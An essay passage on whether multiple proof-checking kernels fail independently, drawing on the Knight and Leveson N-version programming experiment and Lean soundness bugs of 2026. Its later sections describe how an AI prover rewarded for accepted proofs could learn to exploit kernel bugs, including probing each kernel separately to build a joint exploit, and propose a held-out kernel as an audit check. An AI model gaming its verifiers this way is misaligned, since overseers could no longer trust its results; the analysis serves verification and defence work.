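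Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures are shared, meaning that the other checker fails on the same inputs. The shared failures have probability 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The remaining failures overlap by chance on fewer than 1 input in a million, which adds little. The second checker therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about ten, whereas it would have reduced it by a factor of a thousand if the failures were independent. A third checker that also shared those failures would leave the risk at about 1 in 10,000.

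The more reliable the checkers are, the more independent they must be to keep failures from a shared cause no more common than chance overlaps. If each checker fails on 1 input in 1,000, shared causes can account for at most about 1 in 1,000 of its failures. If each fails on 1 input in a million, that limit drops to about 1 in a million.

The difference becomes large when a search makes millions of attempts. If each checker fails on one attempt in a million and a search makes 10 million independent attempts, these are its chances of fooling both checkers at least once:

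| Share of failures that are common to both | Chance that one attempt fools both | Chance over 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10¹² | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| 50% | 1 in 2 million | 99% |

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

N-version programming is the practice of running several versions of a program and comparing the results. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Engineers usually hoped that separately written programs would contain different mistakes, so that a majority vote would give the right answer.

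Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

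Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed.

In their data, the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. Two programs chosen at random failed together on about 13 tests on average, compared with about 0.4 if their failures had been independent. Adding a second program therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 50, rather than nearly 2,000. The calculation above gives about the same reduction if 2% of failures are shared.

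The students had not copied each other's mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved students from both universities. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

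Knight and Leveson do not claim that N-version programming is useless. They tested one task, using programs of only 327 to 1,004 lines. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

More testing is unlikely to show whether very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the levels of reliability that life-critical systems need. By the rule of three, showing that two kernels fail together on fewer than one input in a billion would take three billion representative inputs with no joint failure. Nobody knows what a representative sample of hostile proofs would look like.

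Disagreements between proof checkers are easier to handle than disagreements between an aircraft's computers, because a suspect proof can wait while an aircraft has to keep flying. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turns its signals red whenever its two programs differ. Users of several kernels can do the same by rejecting any proof that at least one kernel rejects, so they don't need a majority vote.

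### How a second kernel did in 2026

The eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the summer give a small test of de Moura's argument. Three needed a metaprogram running in the kernel's process, so comparator would have stopped their exploits without a second kernel. The release notes don't record how other checkers behaved on a fourth bug, in which the kernel failed to recognise some propositions. Of the remaining four, nanoda would have missed only the exploit based on the stuck computation, although a version one week out of date also accepted the Collatz proof. A newer checker, lean-inductive-models, also caught both exploits based on the cache.

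The Collatz proof got past two kernels through two unrelated bugs, so two kernels can accept the same bogus proof even if they have no bug in common. For the stuck computation, one bogus proof also got past both kernels, even though they were written in different languages by different people. The counter overflow was in Lean's runtime, outside the kernel's own code. A checker written in Lean also uses that runtime, so it is less independent of the official kernel than a checker written in Rust, at least for faults of this kind.

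Lean4Lean shared the Collatz fault because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that Lean4Lean "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the official kernel and is not really an independent implementation. In mid-July, the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean would probably all have accepted the Collatz proof.

In the account that skybrian reposted, Lean's developers argue that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. The cache exploits support this argument. So does Stérin's search in March, which broke nanoda and Lean4Lean but not Lean's official kernel, so it found nothing that would have passed both the official kernel and one of the others.

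But the recorded failures overlap far more than independence would predict. One of the four exploits fooled the current version of nanoda, and two fooled a version one week out of date. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the share of bugs that two kernels have in common isn't the same as the share of failing inputs. Still, if nanoda shared a quarter of the official kernel's failures, adding it would reduce the risk only by a factor of four.

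### Searching for a joint failure

Knight and Leveson tested the programs on random radar data, not on data chosen to make two programs fail at once. If an AI prover is rewarded only when every checker accepts a proof, training favors proofs that exploit all the checkers at once, even if nobody tells the prover to cheat. An exploit is rewarded only if it works against every kernel, and one that does earns the full reward on every theorem.

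A second kernel protects training mainly by making it unlikely that a working exploit ever appears. Suppose a joint exploit occurs in one attempt in 10¹², instead of one in a million for a single kernel, and genuine proofs pass 1% of the time. As before, each round of training on accepted proofs multiplies the odds of an exploit by 100, so exploits would make up half of all attempts after six rounds instead of three. The three extra rounds are a short delay, but training cannot reinforce the exploit until it has occurred once, and 10 million attempts have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it.

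That protection is much weaker if the search can test the kernels one at a time. Suppose one attempt in a million hits a bug in Lean's kernel, and one in a million hits a separate bug in nanoda. A blind search for a proof that hits both would need about 10¹² attempts. Searching for each bug separately would take about two million attempts, plus the work of combining the two. Developers can make this harder during training by reporting a single verdict for all the kernels together, but an agent that can download the public code can still run each kernel itself.

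Combining two bugs may be the harder part. Every declaration has to get past both checkers, so an author can't just put two exploits in the same file. If Lean's kernel wrongly accepts declaration A and nanoda wrongly accepts declaration B, Lean's kernel will reject the file because of B, and nanoda will reject it because of A.

The Collatz bug was easy to combine with a bug in another checker, because an author could exploit the second bug in the place that Lean's kernel never checked. The Lean Language Reference notes that the nature of the bug made such combinations possible. Many bugs are harder to combine. If Lean's kernel computed one particular product incorrectly, and nanoda's only bug concerned the names of record types, it might be impossible to write a proof that used both bugs to reach False.

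Suppose that one in ten pairs of bugs, one from each kernel, can be combined. If each kernel has one bug, the chance of a joint exploit is 10%. If each has four, there are 16 pairs, and the chance rises to about 81% if the pairs are independent. Halving the number of bugs in both kernels leaves a quarter as many pairs. Finding and fixing bugs is therefore more useful when users check every proof with both kernels, and the extra kernel is more useful when both have few bugs.

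Once someone has built a joint exploit, using it takes about as much effort as using an exploit for one kernel. The exploit gives a proof of False that both kernels accept, so the attacker has to do the extra work for the second bug only once.

Developers of AI provers could keep one kernel out of training and use it only to recheck a sample of accepted proofs. Training would then not directly reward the prover for exploiting bugs in that kernel. If it rejected a proof that the others had accepted, a person could find out why. But if developers used its results to decide which proofs to reward, the prover would be trained against that kernel too, and they would need another one to check the prover.

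### Which kernels to add

Language models have made it much easier to write additional versions of a program, and The Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with writing many programs from one specification. After the Collatz affair, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent kernels. But writing them with AI could make them less independent. If one model writes five kernels after studying the same official source code, all five may well repeat the same misunderstanding, much as separate students made the same mistakes about angles.

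Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers work out how several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. For Lean, this would mean choosing kernels that handle the riskiest features in different ways. A port of the C++ code to another language can catch memory errors and slips in translation, but it will repeat most mistakes in the original's reasoning. A kernel that handled nested types by another method, did arithmetic without GMP and ran outside Lean's runtime might be slower, but it would share far fewer possible faults with the official one.

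All these kernels would still implement the same logic. If one of Lean's rules were unsound, or if every author followed the same wrong description of a rule, every kernel would accept the same proofs of false statements. Carneiro's consistency proof makes this unlikely for the rules it covers, but Lean 4 has added features that the proof does not cover.
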